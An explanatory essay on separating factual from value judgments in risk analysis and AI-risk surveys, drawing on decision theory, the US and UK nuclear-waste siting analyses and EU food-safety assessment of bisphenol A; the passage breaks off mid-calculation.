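# Separating Factual Questions from Value Questions When Eliciting Input on AI Risk

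## Factual, value and mixed questions about risk

Separating factual questions from value questions is a practice in risk analysis, the field that estimates what harm a hazard could do and helps people decide how to respond. An organisation deciding about a pesticide, a reactor or an AI system needs to know how likely the various harms are and to have some view of how much they matter. Under this practice, it asks these two questions separately, often putting the first to experts and the second to the public, stakeholders or officials. Analysts call a structured procedure for getting such judgments from people, usually as numbers, an *elicitation*. Much of the thinking comes from American disputes over toxic chemicals and nuclear power around 1980. People who write surveys about AI risk face the same problem, since they can easily combine both questions in one short one.

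### Sorting the questions

The answer to a *factual question*, such as how likely an event is, depends on how the world is or will be. A question can be factual even if nobody knows the answer. For example, the number of people who will die in AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2030 is unknown today, but somebody could in principle count them in 2031. The answer to a *value question*, such as how many dollars of benefit justify a given risk of death, depends on what matters and how much. The single answer to a *mixed question* depends on both a belief about the world and a value judgment. In the six examples below, X stands for some event or technology.

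| Question | Kind | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is X by 2030? | Factual | Whether X is going to happen |
| How many people would X kill? | Factual | What X would do |
| How many dollars of benefit justify a one-in-a-million risk of death? | Value | The worth of money against safety |
| Is a death at 20 worse than a death at 80? | Value | The worth of the years lost |
| How concerned are you about X? | Mixed | How likely X seems, and how bad |
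| Is X an acceptable risk? | Mixed | Likelihood, badness, and what else is on offer |

Someone who reports being very concerned about AI-designed viruses may think they are likely, or may think they are unlikely but appalling, and the answer is the same in both cases.

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that calling a risk acceptable means choosing it over something else, so the judgment depends on the alternatives as well as on beliefs and values. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of death might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a toothpaste. They concluded that no all-purpose number can express "acceptable risk" for a society.

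Some questions are easy to misclassify. "What share of Americans think X is unacceptable?" is about values, but it is a factual question because a poll can measure this. Whether those Americans are right is a separate question that a poll can't settle. "How dangerous is coal mining?" is a mixed question, because it is factual only once someone has chosen a unit of measurement, and that choice is partly a value judgment. A guide to risk controversies from the US National Academies cites a comparison by Crouch and Wilson in which American coal mines became much safer over 30 years when measured in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured in accidental deaths per employee. The two measures differed because each miner was digging more coal. A government that needs a certain tonnage might care about the first figure, and a union leader about the second.

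In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, written with Marino and Becker, Allan Mazur thought that worries about a perfect separation had confused more than they clarified. In his example, how many cancers a nuclear plant will cause each year is a factual question, and how many cancers a year people should accept in exchange for its electricity is a value question. He thought that only blatant value statements have to be removed from the factual part, and that values every side shares, or that are too subtle to change the decision, can remain there harmlessly.

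Mazur also tried this out in the late 1970s, when citizens' groups in New York and Minnesota were fighting new high-voltage power lines. He acted as referee between Marino and Becker, who thought the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous, and four experts who did not. Marino and Becker first alleged as facts that such fields can affect people biologically, that the lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show any such effect to be harmless. Most of the experts objected, fairly, that this was too vague to test. Marino and Becker then claimed, much more specifically, that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, physiological stress and several other measurable ways. Two of the experts could now simply disagree. A third still found the claims almost impossible to judge and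 suggested improvements, and the fourth did not comment.

This is only one case, and the person who refereed the dispute wrote the account of it with one of the two sides. It suggests that hostile experts can agree on what they disagree about. The dispute continued, though, because the experts who thought the lines were safe then declined to debate the clarified claims, some because they feared giving their critics credibility.

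### Probability and utility

The main theoretical reason for keeping the questions apart comes from decision theory. Expected-utility theory is the prevailing account of how a person should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. *Utility* is a number that says how good or bad an outcome is for a person or group, on a stated scale. For each available act, the chooser multiplies the probability of every possible outcome by its utility, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total:

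EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o stands for each possible outcome, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the person does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The formula uses both probabilities and utilities, and neither can be worked out from the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The decision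 changes because of *how much* worse some outcomes are than others, even though the chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases.

The forecaster estimates the chance of rain, but the walker's utilities determine how high that chance must be to justify taking an umbrella. With the first set of utilities, leaving the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is below one half. With the second, it is better whenever the chance is below two thirds. A forecast of 60% falls between the two thresholds, so two walkers with these different utilities can both trust it completely and make opposite choices without either making a mistake.

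A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main problems for the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. These are serious problems for the formula, but they weaken less the idea that a decision under uncertainty needs some view of what may happen and some view of how much it would matter.

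Now take a survey that asks people to rate how serious a certain AI risk is, from 0 to 10. Two respondents both answer 7. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of a harm of size 100, on a scale where 0 means no harm. The second thinks there is a 10% chance of a harm of size 10. Their expected harms are equal:

0.01 × 100 = 1, and 0.10 × 10 = 1

Both respondents answered 7, but evidence about the probability would make their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of ten. If a convincing study put the probability at 1%, the first respondent's estimate would stay at 1 and the second's would drop to 0.1. If the study put it at 10%, the first's would rise to 10 and the second's would stay at 1. If both instead learned that the harm could never exceed size 10, the first's estimate would fall to 0.1, while the second would have no reason to change theirs. An official who has only the two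 7s can't tell which study to commission, or whether a measure that limits the damage would reassure either respondent.

There is a complication inside "size". The first respondent may say 100 because she expects far more deaths than the second does, which is a factual disagreement that better evidence could narrow. Or they may expect exactly the same deaths, and she may simply think them ten times as bad. Then no study will bring them together. (The example also assumes that both people mean the same thing by a harm of size 10. If utilities measure only each person's own preferences, as many decision theorists hold, nothing guarantees a common unit.)

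### Who should answer which

Experts usually answer the factual questions about risk and the public answers the value questions, because experts' specialist knowledge is about the facts. A toxicologist knows things about solvents that a factory's neighbours do not, so it would be odd to settle the cancer rate by a vote. But toxicology can't determine how many cancers the neighbours should accept for the sake of the jobs. The toxicologist has no special authority on that question, and the neighbours are the ones who will breathe the air. Similarly, in medicine, a perfectly rational patient may turn down the procedure a doctor recommends and choose a riskier one because it is more comfortable or the recovery is quicker, as the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette points out in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* (1995).

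Laypeople sometimes know the relevant facts. Workers, for example, know how people on the shop floor really use their respirators, which may differ from what the manual describes. On values, Fischhoff and colleagues warned that new and complicated hazards raise issues on which people have no settled preferences, so the wording of a question can greatly influence the answer.

Government agencies had to turn this rough idea into procedure. After public fights over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances, the US Congress asked for a study of how federal agencies judge such risks, and in particular whether it would help to move that work out of the agencies that write the rules. The resulting study, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, popularised two terms. *Risk assessment* means estimating what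 harm could occur and how likely it is. *Risk management* means deciding what to do about a risk, including how much of it to accept.

The Red Book's first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divides risk assessment into four steps. For a solvent, assessors would first establish whether it can cause cancer (hazard identification). They would then work out how the number of cancers rises with the dose (dose-response assessment) and estimate who takes in how much (exposure assessment). They would combine the last two to estimate how many people will fall ill (risk characterization). Risk management comes afterward and brings in politics, economics and engineering. The committee wrote that it "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about which risks are acceptable and which costs are reasonable.

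The Red Book committee's first recommendation was a *conceptual* distinction between risk assessment and risk management, as D. Warner North, who sat on the committee, describes it in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). The committee recommended no radical reorganisation, because it thought the basic problem was missing data, which reorganising would not supply. Its position was milder than one common reading of the Red Book, in which experts do the assessment and the public has no part until management begins. European food law later went further than the committee and assigned assessment and management to different bodies. The committee also admitted that policy considerations "inevitably affect" some choices inside assessment, such as which model to use when estimating the effect of a small dose from experiments with large ones.

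Shrader-Frechette argued from that admission that if policy gets into the assessment, the people whose welfare is at stake should have a voice there too. The Red Book calls these policy choices "inference options", but she argued that the name doesn't change what they are. She added that risks affect health but also consent, fairness and civil liberties, on which scientists have no special standing. Still, she granted that the distinction pushes people to spell out the evidence for their claims, and she did not want members of the public to make scientific judgments. She wanted the public to help decide in advance which default assumptions assessors should use when the science can't settle a question.

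In 1996 the National Research Council reached a similar view in a second report, *Understanding Risk*. Its opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, calls the 1983 view of the last step as a summary of finished science "seriously deficient". The new committee wanted interested and affected people involved at every step, starting with the choice of what to study. One of its cases was a hazardous-waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, where repeated risk studies had failed to persuade opponents. More precise emissions estimates couldn't resolve two of their concerns. Some feared that a new incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. Others suspected that by the time the definitive risk analysis arrived, so much money would have been spent on the plant that no government could refuse it.

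A later chapter, *Deliberation*, keeps the two kinds of question distinct. It describes analysis as the way to answer factual questions, and says one purpose of discussion among scientists, officials and citizens is to find out whether a disagreement comes from the data or from people's values. So the committee objected mostly to a timetable that brought the public in last. It acknowledged that there was little systematic knowledge of what works in public participation, and that the wider discussion it proposed takes time and money and can help people who would benefit from delay.

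### Words that describe and evaluate at once

This all rests on the Scottish philosopher David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only say what is. An argument for a value judgment needs a value judgment among its premises, even if nobody has stated it. To decide whether to go ahead despite a 2% chance of disaster, people therefore need a view about how much risk is too much.

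The point assumes that descriptions can be separated from evaluations, which some words make doubtful. To call an act "cruel" is both to describe it and to condemn it. Philosophers call such words *thick*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* covers the debate over them, which is still open. Philippa Foot claimed that thick words break Hume's rule because they let a plain description entail an evaluation. If a remark causes offence by showing lack of respect, then it is rude, and "rude" is a criticism. The usual reply applies the same argument to a word whose values many people reject. "This is an overt sexual display" would entail that the thing is lewd, and so in one way bad, yet many people can accept the description and see nothing bad in it. Foot's defenders can answer that the thing is still lewd even if people refuse to use the word, just as a dried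 plum is still a prune if someone refuses to call it one.

Surveys on AI risk use many such words. "Disempowerment" describes a change in who makes decisions and also implies that people have lost something they should have kept. Two forecasters could expect the same future, in which AI systems run most companies and most people are content with this, yet give different probabilities of human disempowerment. One might answer 90% because she considers that future disempowerment, while the other answers 5% because he considers it delegation. "Risk" and "safety" may have the same problem, according to a research project described on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds.

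A survey writer can replace a loaded word such as "disempowerment" with a plain description, such as "no government is able to reverse decisions made by AI systems", and ask separately how bad that would be. An argument from the philosopher John McDowell suggests that the description won't match the word's meaning exactly. McDowell doubted that an outsider who did not grasp the point of a moral word could learn to apply it to the same cases as the people who use it. If he is right, any neutral description of "disempowerment" will leave out some futures people fear and include some they don't mind. The description can still work for a forecast, which needs a clear event more than a perfect synonym. But the resulting number is the probability of the described event, and a newspaper that reports it as the probability of disempowerment reintroduces the value judgment.

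## Nuclear waste: experts score the options, others weigh the criteria

In 1974 the police in Denver, Colorado, wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. They said their existing ammunition often failed to stop an attacker, while civil liberties groups said the new bullets would cause worse wounds. Each side had its own ballistics experts, who disagreed about which bullet the police should carry. That question mixes facts and values, and the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who described the case in *Science* in 1976, separated the two. Ballistics experts rated dozens of bullets for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, without saying which they preferred. City officials and residents said how much each of the three should count. When the ratings and weights were combined, the best-scoring bullet was one that neither side had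 argued for. It was better than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them badly, and the city council accepted it.

Denver was lucky that there was a bullet people with quite different values could all prefer to the old one. With nuclear waste, a safer option may cost billions more or move the danger to someone else, so the choice depends heavily on how much weight each criterion gets.

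### Adding up the criteria

Multiattribute utility analysis applies the same division to any choice with several criteria. The US Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) sets out the steps in a plan for comparing possible sites for the country's nuclear waste.

Analysts first list the decision-maker's objectives, such as protecting the public or keeping costs down, taking care not to list any twice. They then choose a measure for each objective. Some can be measured in deaths or dollars, but for others, such as limiting damage to scenery, the analysts have to write a scale that describes each level. Experts then score every option on every measure.

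The value judgments are a separate job. For each measure, somebody has to say how good each score is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. One technique is to look for a midpoint. If an official thinks that cutting deaths from 100 to 40 would be worth as much as cutting them from 40 to zero, then 40 deaths has a utility of 50. Somebody also has to give each measure a weight. The utility of an option is then

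U = w1·U1(x1) + w2·U2(x2) + ... + wn·Un(xn)

Here x1 is the option's score on the first measure, U1(x1) is the utility of that score, and w1 is the weight of the measure. The weights add up to 1.

A simple sum like this is only right if the criteria don't interact, and the department's paper describes a test for that. Two gambles illustrate it. In one, a coin toss decides whether the environment and the budget both do well or both do badly. In the other, the toss decides which does well and which does badly. The sum rates the two gambles equally. A government that could cope with a bad result for either the environment or the budget, but not for both at once, would prefer the second, so it would need a more complicated formula.

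The last step is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the ranking changes. Suppose option X scores 90 on safety and 20 on cost, and option Y scores 60 on safety and 80 on cost. (A high score on cost means cheap.) With equal weights, X gets 55 and Y gets 70. If the weight on safety is w, the totals are

X: 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w

Y: 60w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 20w

The two options score equally when 90w = 60, so X scores higher if the weight on safety is above two-thirds, and Y scores higher if it is below. An official who gives safety a weight of 0.5 and a colleague who gives it 0.6 have different values, but they needn't argue, because both should choose Y. If the colleague's weight were 0.75, they would have a reason to argue, because the colleague should choose X.

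### Why "importance" is the wrong question

The Department of Energy paper warns that the simplest way to get weights, asking people to divide 100 points among the criteria by importance, is likely to be inaccurate. A weight describes the value of moving from the worst score on a measure to the best, so it depends on how far apart those two scores are.

If the safety scale for options X and Y runs in a straight line from 100 deaths (a score of 0) to no deaths (a score of 100), X would cause 10 deaths and Y would cause 40. If the cost scale runs the same way from $6 billion to $5 billion, X would cost $5.8 billion and Y $5.2 billion. Choosing X would then save 30 lives for an extra $600 million, or $20 million per life. An official who gives safety the tipping-point weight of two-thirds would pay exactly that much per life, because the weight values the whole safety range at $2 billion, twice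 the cost range.

Now suppose that better engineering makes every option ten times safer, and the analysts redraw the safety scale to run from 10 deaths to none. X and Y still score 90 and 60 on safety, but X now saves only three lives for its $600 million, or $200 million each. The official should value the new safety range at $200 million, a fifth of the cost range, and cut the weight on safety from two-thirds to one-sixth. But if asked how important safety is, she will probably still say that it matters twice as much as cost. She would then rate X and Y as equal, even though X costs ten times what she is willing to pay per life saved.

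It is better to ask people to trade one thing for another. Analysts describe two imaginary sites that differ on only two measures, then adjust one measure until the policymaker finds the sites equally good. The sites must then have the same utility, which gives an equation for the ratio of two weights. With enough of these equations, analysts can calculate all the weights. The UK committee described below used a related technique, *swing weighting*. People imagine an option that is as bad as possible on every criterion, say which criterion they would most like to move from worst to best, and then rate the other moves against that one.

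### Five sites for American nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the US energy secretary to nominate at least five sites for an underground repository and recommend three of them for "characterization", which meant sinking shafts and testing the rock. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) puts the cost of this work at up to $1 billion a site. In December 1984 the Department of Energy published draft rankings made with three rough methods. Reviewers objected that two of the methods had no firm theory behind them and that the department had misapplied the third, so the department started again with multiattribute utility analysis.

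The 1985 method paper says that separating knowledge from preferences is perhaps the most important thing such methods do. It makes technical experts responsible for describing the sites and estimating the consequences, and policymakers responsible for setting preferences with stakeholders' values in mind. It says the department's own management and staff would supply the trade-offs.

In the finished analysis, which the Department of Energy (1986) published the following May, six panels of specialists estimated how each site would perform on subjects such as radiation safety, transport and cost, and four senior managers in the department's waste office answered the trade-off questions. The managers didn't see the panels' formal estimates, and the panels didn't see the managers' trade-offs, until the analysts had combined them. This made it harder for a manager who favoured the Nevada site,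 for example, to pick a price per death that would help it, although everyone could read the draft rankings from 1984. Neither group was independent, however, because every panel had a leader from the department's headquarters.

The managers decided that preventing one death among the public was worth $4 million, and preventing one death among workers $1 million. They valued avoiding the worst level of damage to scenery at $100 million and avoiding the worst disruption to local communities at $500 million. The table below adds up the department's best estimates of deaths, from both accidents and radiation, and of costs before the repository closes.

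| Site | Rock | Expected deaths | Cost, $ billion | Overall rank | Pre-closure rank without costs | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 40 | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 39 | 10.0 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 43 | 10.6 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 44 | 11.6 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 72 | 14.4 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

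The secretary therefore chose the sites that came first, third and last. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives the reasons.

The sites hardly differed on long-term safety, which was supposed to count for most. The experts expected Hanford to leak the most, but even there they expected releases of only 0.2% of what federal rules allowed over 10,000 years. On the department's utility scale, releases at one-hundredth of the limit scored 99.00 out of 100, and releases at one ten-thousandth scored 99.99. All five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99, so the choice between them depended on effects before closure.

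In the pre-closure analysis, cost far outweighed everything else. The sites differed by more than $5 billion in cost, while all the deaths at Hanford came to about $120 million at the managers' prices. The published prices and ranges imply that the two cost measures had 95% of the weight and the eight measures of deaths had less than 2% between them. The managers would have had to price a public death at roughly $190 million, with their other prices unchanged, to rank Richton Dome above Yucca Mountain in this part of the analysis.

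The department's own siting guidelines, however, put cost in the least important group of considerations, below radiation safety and the environment. The plan in the method paper was to adjust the trade-offs until the weights followed that order, but the weights in the finished analysis don't. Importance is again the problem, because the guidelines ranked the criteria without specifying how much of one was worth how much of another. Once four managers had supplied prices, the least important group determined the ranking of the sites.

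The secretary followed the guidelines. He wrote that the cost estimates were too preliminary to control the result and that Hanford ranked first when they were left out, which he called a telling factor. He also wanted different kinds of rock in case one kind proved flawed, but two of the three sites with the highest overall scores were in salt. The analysts had warned in the foreword that the three best sites might not make the best set of three, because their method scored sites one at a time.

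The argument from rock types seems sound, but the treatment of cost is harder to defend. The department thought its repository cost estimates could be off by 35% either way, so the ranges for Hanford and Yucca Mountain overlap. That overlap is a factual reason to trust the cost ranking less, but leaving costs out altogether amounts to a value judgment that several billion dollars should not count at this stage. The secretary gave both reasons without saying how much the decision depended on each.

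Hanford's first place when costs are excluded also depends on the dollar value assigned to a worker's death. Hanford had by far the most expected deaths, but most were from accidents among repository workers, which were valued at only $1 million each, and its effects on scenery and local communities were small. If worker deaths were valued at $4 million, the same as public deaths, the department's own figures would put Hanford fourth of the five sites without costs, behind Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Richton Dome. Outsiders can calculate this because the department published its scores and dollar values separately. They could not have learned from a single panel's overall ratings that the value assigned to a worker's death affected the ranking.

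### What the critics said

The National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management reviewed the analysis before publication and noticed how heavily the result depended on cost. It concluded that the method was mainly useful for showing what mattered in a decision and should not be used to make the decision. The secretary quoted this to support his choice.

Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, asked what would happen if somebody else set the values. They kept the department's assessments of the sites and replaced the managers with 15 students from an environmental studies college in Washington state. Yucca Mountain fell from first to third for the period before closure, behind Richton Dome and Deaf Smith, and cost mattered much less. Some of the students couldn't imagine a cost that would be too high. Weiner and Quiggle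 concluded that if the public is meant to have a say, then a representative group of citizens or stakeholders should set the utilities. (How to turn many people's weights into one set is a problem of its own.)

The fifteen students were not a representative sample of any group, and only three of them drew each utility curve. But the exercise shows that replacing the managers could change the ranking even if the experts' opinions about the sites stayed the same. Weiner and Quiggle thought the biggest flaw in their study was its reliance on the department's assessments, and they wanted experts chosen by states and tribes to take part in those assessments too.

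None of this settled where the waste would go. The president had already approved the three sites when the secretary announced them on 28 May 1986, according to a trade newsletter report, The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986). The next year Congress changed the law so that the department would study only Yucca Mountain. Yucca Mountain had the highest overall score, but Weiner and Quiggle wrote that the decision was made without methodical analysis and that political feasibility was apparently the only criterion. Even in Texas, which had just been dropped from consideration, an official complained to The Texas Observer (1988) of "political expediency".

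### The British committee

In 1997 Nirex, the agency responsible for disposing of Britain's nuclear waste, lost its final bid to build an underground rock laboratory at Sellafield, where most of the country's high-level waste is stored. After this setback, ministers appointed a Committee on Radioactive Waste Management in 2003 to recommend a method for dealing with the waste, such as burial or continued storage, but not a site. An energy economist chaired the committee, and its members included nuclear consultants and a former chair of Greenpeace UK.

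As in the American analysis, specialists did the scoring. Dietz and Morton (2009), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, describe workshops, attended mostly by scientists and other experts, that scored a shortlist of options on each criterion. The committee members then set the weights themselves, by swing weighting, in a series of meetings. They had put a lot of effort into finding out what weights the public and interest groups would give. They took those answers into account and used them to test whether reasonable changes in the weights would alter the result.

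The public also had a say in the experts' half, which is the largest difference from the American procedure. *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes* (Espejo, 2006) reports that between October 2005 and February 2006, people could comment on the importance of the criteria, the specialists' scores and the options. Stakeholders had also helped choose the specialists, and the committee treated local people as the experts on the well-being of communities near nuclear sites. The committee also held round tables near nuclear sites and recruited four panels of 12 to 16 ordinary citizens, who met over weekends.

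Part of the thinking came from Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk who rejects having experts deliver the facts and elected politicians then apply the public's values. He objects that this separates the choice of facts from the values people will use to interpret them. The two ways of measuring safety in coal mines illustrate the problem. However, Renn doesn't want public impressions to replace technical knowledge. The committee let residents challenge a score for leakage, but specialists produced the scores.

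The committee used the model to check its thinking. After the scoring and weighting, the members compared the options again as a whole, without the formula. Where their overall judgment differed from the model's result, they were supposed to ask why, in case they had missed a value or forgotten a fact. Their July 2006 report recommended deep geological disposal as the best available approach. An independent evaluator quoted by Espejo found the model valid and useful, and thought it had not influenced the recommendations too much: "if anything, the Holistic Analysis dominated".

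This makes it hard to say how much the scores and weights contributed. A model that its users are free to overrule is a real check only if they explain why they overrule it. The American secretary did at least explain why, in a document that outsiders could then criticize in detail.

The committee's recommendations were well received. *Nuclear risk management on stage* (2009), by analysts who had worked with the committee, calls their reception remarkable. But choosing burial in general is much easier than choosing a town. People from Copeland, the district that includes Sellafield and already held 60% of the country's waste, told a European project studying the committee that they feared getting the rest by default, and that only a local veto would give them real power. The evaluator also found that the committee had settled its shortlist before most of the reports on the public's views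 were ready, so participants could reasonably suspect that nobody had read the reports. Dietz and Morton, one of whom had worked on the committee's analysis, thought the committee should have handled uncertainty with explicit probabilities.

### When stakeholders set the weights

In a smaller American exercise, Miley Merkhofer, who had worked on the repository analysis, and his colleagues helped a group of stakeholders choose a site for a hazardous-waste facility. Technical specialists explained the likely consequences of each choice, and the stakeholders themselves decided how serious those consequences were. *Multiattribute utility analysis as a framework for public participation* credits the exercise's success to keeping the two kinds of judgment separate, which let people participate meaningfully without having to settle scientific arguments. This is the organisers' own assessment of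 a single case, and they acknowledged that public participation exercises rarely use the method.

Most consultations invite everyone to speak and sort through the comments afterward. Robin Gregory, a decision researcher who has worked on many environmental disputes in North America, thinks this openness is part of the problem. In *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations*, Gregory (2017) points out that a person with ten or fifteen minutes in front of a panel will sensibly stick to one theme. An angler who also cares about jobs will talk only about fish. Each side brings its own experts, and the format gives them no chance to work out why they disagree.

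Facts and values then get mixed together. In 2013 the premier of British Columbia promised 100,000 jobs over 30 years from liquefied natural gas. Gregory, who thought the number was by then more likely to be under 1,000, argues that such a figure means little until people know whether the jobs are seasonal, whether locals will get them, and how many other jobs will disappear. Those are factual questions, but residents also disagreed about a value question, which was whether the growth would be welcome. Because "jobs" sounds like both a fact and a benefit, a short hearing gives people little opportunity to separate the two. The officials who write the final report end up doing the weighing themselves, in private. After the hearings on the Northern Gateway oil pipeline, citizens waited months while officials wrote 209 recommendations behind closed doors.

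Consultations also avoid weights because trade-offs are unpleasant. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, notes that comparing unfamiliar harms is hard work, and that some people find it offensive to be asked how much money a child's health is worth. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off *protected values*. They are a serious problem for the method because a weighted sum assumes that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. A person who rejects that assumption has no weight to report, and if analysts press her for one anyway, her answer may tell them little about what she values.

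Gregory still thinks most people will face such questions if organisers give them time and ask their permission first. He recommends groups of 10 to 25 people, representing the different sides, who meet six to ten times to work through objectives, measures and trade-offs. His evidence comes from cases, several of them his own, not from trials comparing small groups with open hearings. In one case, about how much water to release down a managed river, residents were at first reluctant to mention that the flow affected the river's smell and sound. They brought it up only after several discussions, and it then became a criterion in the formal comparison.

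## Food safety: one body assesses the risk, another decides

The nuclear waste analysts kept experts and decision-makers apart for one project. The European Union does this permanently for food safety. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which relies on panels of outside scientists, estimates the risks, and the European Commission and the member states decide what to do about them.

The EU set up this division after two food scares. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people who ate infected beef. Ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and the ministry responsible for food safety also looked after farmers. People could reasonably wonder whether concern about beef sales had influenced the official view of the science. In 1999 contaminated animal feed got into the Belgian food supply.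 The authorities reacted slowly, and food businesses lacked the records to trace the affected products, as the University of Reading recounts in its history of EU food law. The next year the Commission published plans for a new system, which led to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002).

### Who does what

Under this law EFSA can't approve or ban anything. It publishes scientific opinions, usually at the Commission's request, though the European Parliament or a member state can also request one. The Commission must take the opinions into account, but it may also consider "other legitimate factors", such as cost, tradition and whether inspectors could enforce a rule. If EFSA finds a possible danger and the science is still uncertain, the Commission may act provisionally as a precaution.

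The law also tries to protect the scientists from outside pressure. Governments and employers may not give panel members instructions that conflict with their independence. Commission officials can attend meetings and clarify points, but they "shall not seek to influence discussions". EFSA also publishes the views of panel members who disagree with the majority. However, this protection is incomplete, because since a 2019 amendment every member state has had a seat on EFSA's management board, which appoints the panel scientists.

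The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body that sets international food standards, has similar rules. Its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) call for a "functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management, to protect the integrity of the science and reduce conflicts of interest. They also treat contact between scientists and managers as essential, since without it managers will ask questions that aren't useful. Its *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020) ask national governments for separation only "to the degree practicable".

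EU law defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of a harmful effect. Severity seems to make it harder to separate facts from values, because whether asthma is worse than infertility, for example, is a value question. For chemicals, EFSA can often avoid ranking harms by calculating a *tolerable daily intake*, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable harm of any kind. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and how sure to be that the intake is safe.

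### A question about bisphenol A

Manufacturers use the chemical bisphenol A in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. In 2015 EFSA set a tolerable intake of 4 micrograms a day per kilogram of body weight. It called this figure temporary because the effects of low doses were uncertain. The next year the Commission asked EFSA to write a protocol for judging the studies, then reassess the risk and set a permanent figure.

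In its request, the Commission named the organs it was worried about and a large US study programme to include. It did not ask for a new estimate of how much bisphenol A people were eating, so the panel had to compare its new limit with exposure estimates from 2015 and couldn't take account of any restrictions introduced since then.

The panel answered seven years later, cutting the tolerable intake by a factor of 20,000 to 0.2 nanograms (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*). Based on the 2015 estimates, people of all ages were consuming 100 to 1,000 times more than that, so the panel concluded that bisphenol A in food was a health concern for everyone.

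| Year | Body | Tolerable intake, nanograms per kg per day | For a 60 kg adult, nanograms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EFSA | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 2015 | EFSA, temporary | 4,000 | 240,000 |
| 2021 | EFSA, draft | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | EFSA, final | 0.2 | 12 |
| 2023 | BfR, Germany | 200 | 12,000 |

### Value choices inside the calculation

The 2023 figure comes from an experiment on young mice whose mothers took in bisphenol A while pregnant and nursing. The offspring's spleens contained a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation. The panel counted this increase as harmful, although it is not itself an illness, because the cells play a part in autoimmune diseases and some kinds of asthma. The 2015 figure was based on a change in mouse kidney weight.

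Choosing Th17 cells over the other candidates made little difference. Effects on ovaries, sperm and uric acid appeared at doses no more than seven times higher, so using any of them would still have cut the 2015 limit by a factor of thousands. Accepting changes of this kind as harm without direct proof that they lead to disease mattered much more.

Elliott (2019), in *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, describes a similar choice about how to define endocrine disruptors. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined them as substances that interfere with the body's hormones. The EU and the World Health Organization also required that this interference harm health, so a chemical can meet the EPA's definition but not theirs on the same evidence.

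After choosing the effect, toxicologists apply a safety factor. They customarily take the highest dose that did no harm in animals and divide it by 100. Ten of that is in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and the other ten is because some people are more sensitive than others. EFSA did this for bisphenol A in 2006, starting from studies of rodents:

5 mg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg per kg per day

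How much more sensitive people are than rodents is a factual question, and the round number is a convention used when nobody knows the answer. How large a margin to keep in the meantime depends partly on values. A larger margin makes it less likely that a danger is missed, but more likely that useful products are taken off the market needlessly. Elliott points out that choosing a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 makes an assessment more favourable either to health or to economic development.

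Better data can replace part of the convention. Toxicologists usually split the tenfold allowance for species into 4 for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical, and 2.5 for how strongly the tissues react. By 2023 the panel had measurements of bisphenol A in the blood, which implied that a person reaches the same internal exposure as a mouse on about one sixty-fifth of the dose. It used that ratio in place of the 4, which turned a mouse dose of about 530 nanograms into a human one of 8.2. Then it applied the remaining factors:

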